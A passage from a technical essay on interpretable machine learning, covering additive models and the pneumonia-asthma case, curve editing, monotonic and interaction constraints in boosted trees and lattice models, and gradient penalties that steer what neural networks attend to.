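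and the risk is 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·¹⁵), or 54%. For a 40-year-old with the same readings, age contributes −0.27 instead, and the risk is 38%. A contribution is fixed in log-odds but not in percentage points. One extra point raises a risk of 10% to 23%, and a risk of 50% to 73%.

### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a project at several American institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying.

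Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma did die less often than the others, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. But a hospital that used the model's predictions to decide whom to admit would have sent them home without that care.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed removing. For example, if pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The project used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a weight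 that anyone could see and change.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues went back to another of the project's data sets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% died, and had 46 features. They also tried a much larger problem, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. The AUCs were:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
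| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The differences on the pneumonia data are small. The table has no neural network, but the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUC on the same data, which would put them roughly level with the best additive model. Much of the additive model's lead over logistic regression came from fitting curves to the original measurements. For the regression, medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges, and when Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model those ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

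The pneumonia model with pairs had 56 graphs, and the one for asthma showed a negative contribution to predicted risk. A doctor who sees this can set the contribution to zero or redraw it as positive. Because every graph averages zero, removing one does not push the predictions up or down overall. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the earlier project had not noticed and which may have the same cause as the asthma result. The heart-rate graph was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because someone had recorded all normal heart rates as 0, which left no patients in that range.

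A test score can't confirm that the asthma repair was right. The test patients had the same doctors and intensive care as the training patients, so a model that keeps the asthma pattern will tend to score slightly better on them. Zero is not the true effect of asthma either. Untreated asthmatics probably have an above-average risk, but no one can measure it from records of patients who were treated.

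The readmission model had 3,956 features and 4,456 graphs, too many to read through. Caruana and colleagues instead took one patient at a time and ranked the graphs by how much each contributed to that patient's predicted risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the four largest contributions all came from counts of earlier hospital stays. This ranking explains the prediction, but an error like the asthma one could go unnoticed if its graph rarely ranks near the top for any patient.

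### Editing a curve

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a browser tool that lets doctors and other specialists edit an additive model without writing code. Users can select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it, replace it with a straight line, set it to zero, or make it rise or fall steadily. The tool immediately recalculates accuracy for all cases, for the cases the edit affects, or for a subgroup such as women. It logs every edit, and users can undo them.

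A physician and three researchers used the tool on the pneumonia data, starting with the effect of age. Predicted risk dropped sharply above age 100, to the level of patients 30 years younger, probably because the data included so few people that old. They replaced the drop with a flat line. This lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004, and the model now wrongly predicted that two survivors among the 28 affected patients in the sample would die. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, because women live longer. The group then set the effect of asthma to zero.

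Some edits depend on values as much as on medical knowledge. In a model for sepsis in children, the physician raised the risk for extremely low blood pressure readings because a false alarm is safer than a missed case, even though most of those readings were probably measurement errors. Seven data scientists who tried the tool on a loan model disagreed about a curve that gave applicants with almost no debt slightly lower scores. Five thought the pattern made sense because such people have little experience with loans. Two of them raised the score anyway, one because people should not be penalized for having no debt. The same study also reported a worry that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

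Edits can also reduce accuracy far more than they did in the pneumonia model. Hsiao and colleagues predicted where the ground had slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, using 7,291 sites. Their EBM gave a lower risk where groundwater was very shallow, and for some combinations of strong shaking and shallow water, which contradicts the physics. Only 21 training sites had groundwater less than 0.7 metres down, and the ground had slid at two of them. The researchers replaced the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance to the river with curves that follow the expected direction, and corrected the matching surfaces. Accuracy on test sites fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 predictions but introduced 109 errors.

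They accept this in exchange for a model that agrees with physics, and suspect that a missing feature, such as soil type, explains the odd patterns. If so, the original curves were acting as a proxy for soil type, which may work in Christchurch but fail in another city. The test sites came from the same earthquake as the training sites, so the experiment can't show whether the edited model would do better elsewhere.

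Correlated features make editing riskier. Suppose two lab measurements, x and z, are nearly identical, and the model's curves for them are 3x and −2z. Together they contribute about x, which is sensible. If a doctor looks only at the falling curve for z, finds it implausible and deletes it, the remaining 3x is three times the right effect. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a simulation where two features differed only by a small random amount and their fitted curves were near mirror images of each other.

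Dropping a feature and retraining the model can let other features take over its role. A pneumonia model retrained without the asthma feature could recover some of the pattern from wheezing or chronic lung disease, where it would be harder to spot. Setting the asthma curve to zero without retraining avoids this. GAM Changer lists the features on which the patients affected by an edit differ most from everyone else. This can alert the user to a correlation, but the user still has to work out whether another curve needs changing too.

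### Several sets of curves for the same data

The problem with x and z arises whenever some function of one feature closely matches a function of another. The model can then add any multiple of the first function to one feature's curve and subtract the same multiple of the second from the other's, and its predictions will hardly change, so the data cannot determine which curves are right. Statisticians call this concurvity, and centring the curves does not remove it.

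*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) added a term to the training loss that penalises correlation between the curves' contributions. On a simulated problem with seven features, the penalised model picked out the three that directly produced the outcome. Zhang and colleagues used the same problem to argue that such a selection can still mislead. When they replaced one of the three with a closely related feature, the typical error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, about as much as it varied between training runs. When two features are identical, the penalty makes the model use just one of them, and the choice is as arbitrary as the lasso's. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several good models instead of one, which amounts to looking at part of the Rashomon set.

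The choice of algorithm also changes the curves. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several algorithms on the Broward County data. Four of them had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745 but showed different effects of race on risk. A variant of the EBM that always picks the most useful feature next, instead of cycling through the features in turn, showed almost no effect. The standard EBM showed a much larger one, and the splines showed a strong one. Someone who saw only the EBM variant might conclude that race played no part, but that model may have captured the same differences through correlated features.

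Chang and colleagues favour tree-based models, partly because these can reveal oddities in the data that smooth curves hide. In intensive care records, the EBM's predicted risk dropped sharply where a measure of lung function was exactly 332. That was the average value, which someone had filled in for patients who had not had the test, mostly the healthier ones. A spline could not bend sharply enough to show the drop, and it was distorted at nearby values. The EBM also showed dips in risk near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attributed to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds.

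The second finding is less certain than the first. When the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based models still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. A sudden step in an EBM's curve is therefore a reason to check the records, as with the value of 332, but weak evidence by itself.

### Too many pairs

Adding terms for pairs of features improves accuracy much more on some data sets than on others. In *NODE-GAM*, Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021) fitted the curves with a neural network. On bike-hire data, the typical error was about 101 bicycles an hour without pairs and 50 with them. A single curve for the hour can't express how differently the time of day affects bike hire on working days and days off. On data about customers leaving a company, pairs raised the AUC only from 0.849 to 0.850.

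Pairs of features make a model harder to read in two ways. First, a single feature's effect can be split between its own curve and a pair's surface, so two models that make the same predictions may have different graphs. NODE-GAM fixes this with a step called purification, which moves as much of the effect as possible from the surfaces into the curves. Second, pairs add more graphs to read, and purification doesn't solve that. In one EBM for bike hire, a reader has to combine a curve with seven surfaces to find the effect of the hour.

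The obvious response is to keep fewer pairs of features and choose them better. The EBM's standard method, FAST, picks the pairs that most reduce the errors left by the single-feature curves. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) introduce TabDistill, which starts with a neural network already trained on large numbers of artificial tables. TabDistill fits this network to the data, finds which combinations of features influence its prediction for each case, and passes the most frequent ones to an EBM. They ranked nine selection methods on 79 small data sets, allowing between one and eight interactions. TabDistill's average rank was 3.5 for predicting quantities and 3.1 for predicting categories, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for FAST (lower is better). Ranks don't show how large the gains were. All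 the data sets had fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten features. Some of the chosen interactions may also involve three features, which a flat graph can't show.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes models, called CALMs, that use no surfaces and can instead have several curves for a feature, each for a different situation. In a bike-hire model, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the working-day curve adds 246 rentals, while the day-off curve subtracts 122. To find the situations, the method trains a boosted model, looks for features whose effect in that model varies from case to case, and grows a small tree for each of these features to separate the cases. It then fits the curves to the original data.

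On 24 data sets, CALMs were more accurate than an EBM without pairs on 11 and level on 13. Compared with an EBM with pairs, they were more accurate on one, level on 12 and less accurate on 11, so the simpler graphs do lose some accuracy. CALMs needed about eight extra curves on average, while the EBM with pairs used about 15 surfaces. In a study with 25 people, participants answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour correctly from CALM's curves and 34% from the EBM-style graphs. The researchers did not vary the order in which people saw the two, so practice may account for part of the gap, and 54% is not a high score for graphs meant to be read at a glance. If moving the hour from 6 to 7 switches a CALM to another temperature curve, the prediction also jumps by an amount that the hour's curve doesn't show. The graph marks such places with a dotted line.

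Koike (2026), in *BAM*, instead builds the whole model from pairs of features and makes each pair's surface a single smooth hill or valley. A model of survival on the Titanic has three surfaces: sex and class, age and class, and sex and the number of siblings or spouses aboard. For one passenger, who died, these contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. Adding the constant of −0.010 gives −1.92, which means a 13% chance of survival.

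With 15 surfaces, the typical error on bike hire was 66, compared with 100 for an EBM without pairs and 49 for one with them. On four of the other five data sets, Koike's model was slightly less accurate than even the EBM without pairs, and on the Titanic data the difference was much too small to distinguish from noise. The result also depends on the random numbers that training starts from, so another run could produce a different set of surfaces. Koike trained each model ten times and kept the one that fitted the training data best.

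## Monotonic and interaction constraints as guardrails, since 2016

The earthquake researchers edited their curves after training so that predicted risk moved in the direction expected from physics. A monotonic constraint fixes the direction before training. This is most useful for models too complex to edit by hand, such as boosted trees with thousands of leaves, because the constraint guarantees the direction however complicated the rest of the model is.

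Let z be the feature to constrain and x all the others. A model f is monotonically increasing in z if

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z)

for every x, every z and every positive δ. A decreasing constraint reverses the inequality. The rule about earlier offences for the COMPAS rival is an increasing constraint. It allows equal predictions, so a model that ignores earlier offences altogether also satisfies it.

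By 1955, statisticians had a method for ensuring that predictions never fall as a single feature rises, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. It starts with the average outcome at each value of the feature. Wherever an average is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and gives both their common mean. Default rates of 10%, 30%, 20% and 40% in four groups of equal size become 10%, 25%, 25% and 40%. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, trace monotonic decision trees back to 1992 and monotonic neural networks to 1993. Most of this work used the constraints to bring in prior knowledge and reduce overfitting. Monotonic constraints are now a routine setting in the main programs for boosted trees. In XGBoost, a user only needs to add a list such as (1, −1, 0), which makes predictions rise with the first feature and fall with the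 second and leaves the third unconstrained (*Monotonic Constraints*, XGBoost documentation).

### How boosted trees keep the direction

Suppose the constraint is an increasing one on earlier offences. While it grows each tree, the program does three things:

1. When it considers a split on earlier offences, it calculates the values of the two new leaves. If the side with fewer offences has the higher value, it rejects the split.
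2. If it keeps the split, it takes the midpoint of the two values. Nothing that later grows on the low side may exceed the midpoint, and nothing on the high side may fall below it.
3. When it later splits one of these branches on another feature, such as age, both new branches inherit the limits.

For example, a split at three earlier offences might give leaf values of −0.2 and 0.4, with a midpoint of 0.1. Without the limits, the program could then split the low side by age and give people under 23 a value of 0.5. A 20-year-old with two earlier offences would get a higher predicted risk than one with five, although the first split was in the right order. With the limit, the young people on the low side get at most 0.1. A comment in scikit-learn's test file *test monotonic contraints* gives such reversals as the reason for limiting the descendants as well as the two leaves. Two widely used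 programs, scikit-learn (in *grower.py*) and XGBoost (in *split_evaluator.h*), use the same midpoint rule.

The rule works because two defendants who differ only in their number of earlier offences follow the same path down the tree until a split on that number separates them. After that split, the one with fewer offences can only reach leaves with values at or below the midpoint, and the other can only reach leaves with values at or above it. If no split separates them, they reach the same leaf.

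A boosted model adds up many such trees. If no tree's output falls when z rises, their sum doesn't fall either. This remains true after multiplying each tree by a positive learning rate and converting the total to a probability, so the guarantee covers every possible input.

A sum of trees can rise steadily even if some of the trees fall, so requiring every tree to follow the constraint is stricter than necessary. If an early tree makes the jump between three and four offences too large, no later tree can reduce it, though a low learning rate limits the excess.

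Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020) showed in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* that the midpoint rule is also stricter than necessary within a single tree. They showed this for LightGBM, a rival to XGBoost that used the rule at the time. In their example, the first split gives values of 0.3 and 0.6. The features could be earlier offences, which has the constraint, and age, which doesn't. The program then splits the high side by age, giving 0.5 for older people and 0.8 for younger ones. If the right value for young people with few offences is 0.7, it would satisfy the constraint, because young people with many offences have 0.8, but the midpoint rule caps it at 0.45. Auguste and colleagues proposed two looser methods. The faster one caps the whole low side at 0.5, the lowest value on the high side. The slower one keeps separate limits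 for young and old, which allows 0.7.

They also noticed that a split on a constrained feature near the top of a tree restricts almost every leaf below it, which the greedy search doesn't take into account. They therefore discount the gain from such splits, most heavily near the top. At a setting of 2, the program avoids them on the first two levels if it has any alternative, counts half their gain on the third level and three quarters on the fourth. They tested the methods on census records of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000, with predictions constrained not to fall as age, education or weekly hours rose. On these data, the faster method with this discount reduced the loss only slightly compared with the midpoint rule, by up to 1% early in training and about 0.1% later on.

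Monotonic constraints can also make XGBoost's trees needlessly shallow, according to its documentation. To save time, XGBoost usually groups a feature's values into bins and considers splits only between bins. The constraint may rule out all of those splits. Using more bins can help.

### Lattice models

In 2016 Maya Gupta and colleagues at Google described another way to get the same guarantee, using a look-up table. A lattice model first rescales each feature with a curve made of straight segments. It stores a score at each point of a grid, and for a case that falls between grid points it blends the scores around it. The smallest possible grid for a student's undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and score on the law school admission test (LSAT) has four entries:

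| | Low GPA | High GPA |
|---|---|---|
| Low LSAT | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| High LSAT | 0.70 | 0.95 |

A student halfway along the GPA scale and a quarter of the way up the LSAT scale gets 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.825 = 0.54. Going from the lowest GPA to the highest adds 0.30 for students with the lowest LSAT score, 0.25 for those with the highest, and a weighted average of the two for everyone in between. If both gains are positive, the score rises with GPA at every LSAT score. Training therefore only has to enforce a short list of inequalities between neighbouring entries and a similar list for the rescaling curves. After each adjustment, the program moves any values that violate these inequalities to the nearest ones that satisfy them.

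Unlike an additive model without pairwise terms, a lattice can let the effect of GPA depend on the LSAT score. But with three grid points per feature, its table needs 9 entries for two features and about 3.5 billion for 20. Models with many features therefore add up small lattices that each use only a few features. As with trees, the sum is monotonic because each lattice is.

### Limiting which features can combine

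A monotonic constraint doesn't stop a model from treating groups of people very differently. Each earlier offence could add a lot to the predicted risk of one racial group and nothing to that of another, and the model would still be monotonic. An interaction constraint can rule this out. The user sorts the features into groups, such as {age, earlier offences} and {employment, housing}, and the program may only combine features from the same group on a path through a tree. If the groups don't overlap, a tree that starts with a test on age can only go on to test age and earlier offences. The whole model then has the form

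f = g₁(age, earlier offences) + g₂(employment, housing)

Each part may contain hundreds of trees, but if a part uses only two features, a person can plot it as a surface. If every group has only one feature, the model is additive, with one curve per feature.

A lender might use an interaction constraint to keep its model from valuing income differently in different neighbourhoods. If income and postcode are in separate groups, a given rise in income changes the log-odds by the same amount everywhere. Postcode can still raise or lower scores by itself, so the constraint is no substitute for leaving out a feature the lender shouldn't use. It can also fail unnoticed if a feature that closely tracks postcode, such as the name of the local branch, is in the same group as income.

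How much accuracy an interaction constraint sacrifices depends on whether the forbidden combination matters. Banning pairs of features would greatly reduce accuracy on the bike-hire data, where pairs mattered so much, but would barely reduce it when predicting which customers will leave. In the extreme case where people reoffend if exactly one of two conditions holds, a model that couldn't combine the two conditions would learn nothing from them.

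### Law students, borrowers and schools

Wang and Gupta proposed using monotonic constraints for ethical as well as statistical reasons. They argue that some inputs should never count against a person. They call this a deontological approach, meaning it sets a rule for how the model treats each individual, whereas criteria such as statistical parity are based on overall results for groups.

Their main example uses records of 27,234 American law students to predict from LSAT score and GPA who would pass the bar exam. Even with 19,064 training examples and only two features, unconstrained models penalised some students for a higher LSAT score or GPA. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, a neural network rated those with a GPA of 2.7 above those with 3.5. At a GPA of 2.5, it rated an LSAT score of 10 above one of 15. Boosted trees had similar faults, and an additive model penalised some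 students for a higher GPA. The models probably overfitted because few students had such combinations of LSAT score and GPA. Adding two constraints to the additive model removed all its penalties.

| Model | Constraints | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 2 | 94.97% |
| Additive model | 0 | 94.89% |
| Neural network | 0 | 94.89% |
| Boosted trees | 0 | 94.80% |

But the table shows little about accuracy. In the full data set 94.86% of students passed, so a model that predicts a pass for everyone does about as well as any of these. The gap between the two additive models is about four students in the test set. When a tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, repeated the experiment with a different split of the data, the boosted trees ranked first instead of last, with 95.16% accuracy. A lattice model had 94.80% without constraints and 94.87% with them. AUC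 would have been a better measure, since it depends on how well a model ranks the few students who failed below those who passed.

Wang and Gupta point out that clean data can produce the same kind of violation. If one large university gave every student a GPA of 2.7, that GPA would be evidence that a student went there, and a model might be right to treat it as a special case. A monotonic constraint would remove this pattern too. That is a loss if the model is meant to predict as accurately as possible, but may not be if it is meant to reward higher grades.

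Wang and Gupta's second example used data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers. The training data had only 122 cases of people three or more months behind on a payment, and their default rates varied erratically, so a model without constraints rated people five or six months behind as safer than people two or three months behind. In a model with two features, one constraint fixed this without lowering accuracy. With all 24 features and six constraints, test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%, or about 70 more wrong predictions among 6,000 customers. Wang and Gupta attribute the fall to chance, because accuracy on the training data barely changed.

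### Equal treatment and unequal averages

A constraint can also favour people who are worse off, by requiring that a poorer applicant never score below a richer one who is otherwise identical. This does not guarantee that poorer applicants will do at least as well on average. Suppose, for example, that a scholarship model uses family wealth and whether a student has many extracurricular activities.

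| | Few activities | Many activities | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, richer student | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Score, poorer student | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Share of richer students | 20% | 80% | |
| Share of poorer students | 80% | 20% | |

The poorer student has the higher score in both columns, so the model is monotonic in the required direction. But the average score is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 for richer students and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42 for poorer students. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every subgroup reverses overall. It happens here because activities matter much more to the score than wealth, and most poorer students have few of them.

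Wang and Gupta proved a limit on how large the reversal can be. Let C be the largest value of P(x | richer)/P(x | poorer) for any combination x of the other features. If scores are never negative, then

Σ f(x, richer) P(x | richer) ≤ Σ f(x, poorer) P(x | richer) ≤ C × Σ f(x, poorer) P(x | poorer)

The left-hand sum is the average score of richer students. The first step uses the constraint to replace each richer student's score with that of a poorer student with the same x. The second step replaces the richer students' distribution of x with the poorer students', which can't shrink any term by more than a factor of C. So the richer group's average is at most C times the poorer group's.

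In the example, C is 80%/20% = 4, and the limit is 4 × 0.42 = 1.68. Since no score can exceed 1, the limit rules out nothing. The lemma is informative only when the groups are already similar. For example, if 55% of richer and 50% of poorer students had many activities, C would be 1.1. Adding features usually weakens the limit, because the ratios multiply when features are independent within each group, so two such features with a ratio of 4 each give C = 16.

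Their experiment with 619,327 funding requests from American teachers fits this pattern. The model predicted which requests the charity DonorsChoose would class as exciting, with constraints that favoured poorer schools and projects reaching more students. They measured the largest gap in selection rate that favoured a richer group of schools over a poorer one. The constraints cut this gap from 0.70 to 0.02 percentage points with two features, and from 0.75 to 0.26 with 28 features. AUC with 28 features stayed at 0.746. The gaps were tiny even before the constraints, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen where groups differ as sharply as in the table above.

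They also proved that replacing a model with the nearest monotonic one can't widen the poorest group's shortfall against the richest. It can widen the gap for groups in the middle, and in their example one such gap grew from 0.85 to 1.2. Equal group averages don't guarantee that similar individuals are treated alike. For example, a sports team could accept all the men above a certain height and all the women below it. It might then accept equal shares of men and women, but at every height it would accept one sex and reject the other.

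### The price of monotonicity

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured what the constraints cost on five public data sets about loan defaults and bankruptcies, using XGBoost, LightGBM and a third program, CatBoost. The price is the relative loss of performance:

price in AUC = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints)/AUC without constraints × 100%

For the Brier score, the performance loss is the percentage by which the score rises. For AUC, it is the percentage by which the score falls, so a fall from 0.800 to 0.792 is a loss of 1%. The same fall cuts the model's lead over chance (an AUC of 0.500) from 0.300 to 0.292, or by 2.7%, so losses look somewhat smaller as percentages of AUC than as percentages of that lead.

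Koklev trained each pair of models on the same cases and chose the settings for each model separately, from 625 combinations on four of the data sets and 256 on the largest. To estimate the uncertainty in the performance lost to the constraints, Koklev used a paired bootstrap, which draws a new test set at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and compares both models on it. The middle 95% of the results from 1,000 draws form an interval. Because an unusually hard draw affects both models, much of the chance variation cancels out.

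The table gives the range across the three programs. Negative prices mean that the constrained model did better.

| Data set | Cases | Features constrained | Price in AUC | Price in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | −0.7% to 1.9% |
| Polish bankruptcies | about 10,500 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | 12.7% to 13.0% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 0.8% |
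| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Lending Club | about 1,050,000 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | −0.2% to 0.1% |

The interval for the loss in AUC excluded zero in 10 of the 15 comparisons, but whether it did depended more on the size of the test set than on the size of the loss. On Lending Club, with 225,277 test loans, a loss of 0.1% was clearly above zero. On the German data, with 300 test cases, a loss of 1.1% had an interval from −1.0% to 3.2%. The average loss was slightly lower for CatBoost (0.6%) than for the other two programs (0.9%), but losses varied far more between data sets than between programs.

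All three programs lost a measurable amount of AUC on the Taiwanese customers, whom Wang and Gupta had also studied. Koklev constrained more features and used different models, but the result makes it less likely that the earlier loss of accuracy was entirely due to chance.

The loss was serious on the Polish company data. The area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how many false alarms a model raises to find a given share of the bankruptcies, fell by 14–16%. For someone trying to spot failing companies, this matters more than the 13% rise in the Brier score, which was small in absolute terms. Only 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt, so a forecast of 4.7% for every company would already have a Brier score of 0.045, and the 13% rise was from a score lower than that.

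Koklev suspects the problem was too many constraints for the amount of data. That may be right, but five data sets are too few to confirm it. Give Me Some Credit had constraints on nearly the same share of its features and lost almost nothing, but it also had 14 times as many cases. Or some of the 41 constraints may have been wrong.

Koklev's experiment with deliberately reversed constraints, run only in XGBoost, offers some support for this. Reversing every constraint, so that a higher income had to mean a higher risk of default, for instance, raised the average performance loss from 0.9% to 8.6% of AUC and from 3.0% to 11.0% of the Brier score. On Give Me Some Credit, the AUC loss rose from 0.2% to 21.2%. On the Polish data, however, the loss from reversed constraints was only 1.6 times the loss from the supposedly correct ones, so the 41 original directions can't have been much better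 than their opposites. Koklev suggests reconsidering the specification when its performance loss is close to that of reversed constraints, and by that standard the Polish constraints need to be reconsidered.

A reversed constraint usually pushes the feature out of the model rather than making the model predict the opposite of the truth. If defaults fall with income but the constraint requires them to rise, the program will find hardly any permitted split on income that helps. The loss in accuracy therefore depends mostly on how valuable the constrained features were. It was largest on Give Me Some Credit, where the constraints covered all three counts of late payments. By the same logic, a wrong constraint on a minor feature will lower accuracy too little for anyone to notice from the accuracy figures.

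The constraints didn't make the models smaller either. On four of the five data sets, the best XGBoost model with constraints used deeper trees than the best one without. On Give Me Some Credit, the trees were nine levels deep with constraints and three without. A person could rely on the direction of six effects in the constrained model, but couldn't follow its calculations or those of the unconstrained model.

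These accuracy losses are small partly because Koklev left features unconstrained when their effect was ambiguous, and checked the directions of the constraints against the training data. Koklev also split each data set into training and test cases only once, and the bootstrap doesn't measure how much the loss would vary with a different split.

### When all else is not equal

The definition of monotonicity compares people who differ in only one feature, but such people may not exist in real data. Two of the Polish features are total liabilities divided by total assets and the inverse of that ratio, so neither can change without the other. Koklev constrained both in consistent directions, so a company that takes on more debt gets a higher predicted risk from each. If only the first ratio had been constrained, the model could have learned any pattern from the second, including one in which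 more debt lowered the risk, and still passed every test of monotonicity in the first.

The developers of the explainable boosting machine raised this problem in InterpretML's *Monotone models*, a GitHub discussion. When they enforced constraints during training, they found that models tended to reproduce the blocked effects through correlated features. A constraint on asthma in the pneumonia model could fail in the same way as dropping the feature and retraining. The developers therefore almost always recommend editing the curves after training, for instance with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. They make exceptions for exploratory work and for cases where the user is certain that the true relationship is monotonic, as in some physical systems.

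A constraint during training lets the other features compensate, which protects accuracy but may leave the predictions for real people much as they were. An edit after training changes those predictions, because the other curves stay fixed, but it can reduce accuracy much more, as it did in the earthquake model. So when a monotonic constraint barely reduces accuracy, it may have matched the truth, or other features may have compensated for it. Comparing the constrained and unconstrained models' predictions for actual applicants, instead of just their AUCs, would help to tell which.

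Some users in the discussion worked in regulated industries and wanted constraints on every feature, and the developers agreed that it was best to enforce them during training. One user wanted them because lenders must explain refusals. If a model's predicted risk is high at both ends of the debt scale, a lender may have to give applicants both "debt too high" and "debt too low" as reasons, which makes no sense to them. Constraining the predicted risk to move in only one direction as debt rises prevents this.

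Sometimes, though, risk really is high at both ends of a feature's range. Suppose the true risk of death is 30% for patients with low blood pressure, 10% for those with normal pressure and 30% for those with high pressure, with equal numbers in each group. The best curve that never falls predicts 20%, 20% and 30%. It understates the risk for patients with low pressure by a third and doubles it for those with normal pressure. XGBoost's own demonstration uses simulated data in which the outcome follows a wave around a rising trend, and the constrained model keeps the trend but loses the real wave. For this reason, Koklev advises leaving features such as age unconstrained, and plotting an unconstrained model first to see which effects change direction. When a user asked InterpretML for curves with a single peak, a developer suggested finding the highest point and making the curve rise before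 it and fall after it. A curve that falls to its lowest point and then rises would suit blood pressure, and could be built the same way.

Mistaken beliefs are hardest to detect when the training data also support them. On the German data, Koklev required that predicted risk never rise with years at the present address, reasoning that a long residence indicates stability. A recent arrival therefore never gets a better prediction than an otherwise identical person who has lived at the same address longer. On the Taiwanese data, the constraints included marital status, because single people default more often than married people on average. The model can therefore never rate a single person as safer than an otherwise identical married person, even if age or income entirely explains the difference between the averages. An unconstrained model might have learned the same rule, but it would not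 have had to.

TensorFlow's tutorial puts an increasing constraint on the same marital status column. Koklev assumes that the code for married people comes before the one for single people, but the tutorial labels code 1 as single and code 2 as married. The software enforces the numerical order either way, so either Koklev or the tutorial has the groups reversed. Adding the constraints barely changed the tutorial's accuracy, from 81.68% to 81.72%.

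## Training neural networks to give acceptable reasons, since 2017

A monotonic constraint suits features that mean something on their own, such as income or the number of earlier offences. In an x-ray, each feature is the brightness of one pixel, and nobody can say whether the predicted risk should rise or fall as a given pixel gets brighter. But a radiologist can say which parts of the image matter and what to look for in them. Since 2017, researchers have tried to build such knowledge into the training of neural networks, so that people can check the reasons for a prediction as well as the prediction.

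### Penalising the wrong inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, worked with the input gradient, which measures how much a network's output changes when one input changes very slightly. The builder marks the inputs that shouldn't matter in a mask, A, which is 1 for an input to ignore and 0 for any other. Training then minimises

prediction loss + λ Σ (A × input gradient)²

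where the sum covers every input of every training case. The mask can differ from case to case, so the builder can mark the top left corner of one picture and the bottom right of another.

They tested the penalty on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where their small network classified 96% of the test images correctly. They then added a grey patch, four pixels by four, to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the patch's shade depended on the digit (255 for a 0, 230 for a 1, 205 for a 2 and so on), but in the test images it was random. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. With the penalty applied to the patches, test accuracy returned to the level of the ordinary digits.

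The usual method of choosing λ on a validation set fails here. If that set is taken from the training images, it has the same telltale patches, so a network that relies on them scores better. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction loss. A λ off by a factor of ten made little difference, but one far above that range left the network guessing.

Marking inputs takes work, but it is sometimes enough to mark a small share of the examples. In a toy problem where two rules predicted the answer equally well, the network always learned the same one. Marks on about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made it learn the other rule, and 50 marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them. Ross and colleagues also tried to avoid human marking by training a network, marking the inputs with the largest gradients, training another network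 with those marks, and repeating the process. On the patched digits, the second network matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, but the last one had partly gone back to using the patches, so a person still has to examine the series and choose a network.

A more basic objection is that the penalty acts only on the slope of the network's output, and a network can rely on an input even where that slope is zero. The training patches had only ten shades. A network whose output stayed flat around each shade and jumped between shades could identify the digit from the patch without being penalised. The test results show that this didn't happen, but a low penalty alone could not have shown it. The network can also switch to an unmarked input that carries the same information, as the pneumonia model could use wheezing in place of asthma. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) replaces the mask with pairs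 of inputs that differ only in something irrelevant, and penalises differences in how the network's internal features contribute to its two predictions. This measures the effect of a whole change in the input rather than a slope, but someone has to supply the pairs.

### Staying close to a small tree

An explanation penalty affects which inputs a network uses, but a person still can't follow how the network combines them. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, therefore penalised networks that a small decision tree could not imitate. They measured this in three steps:

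1. Collect the network's yes-or-no predictions for the training cases.
2. Fit a decision tree to those predictions, not to the true outcomes, and prune it.
3. Count how many tests an average case goes through before it reaches a leaf.

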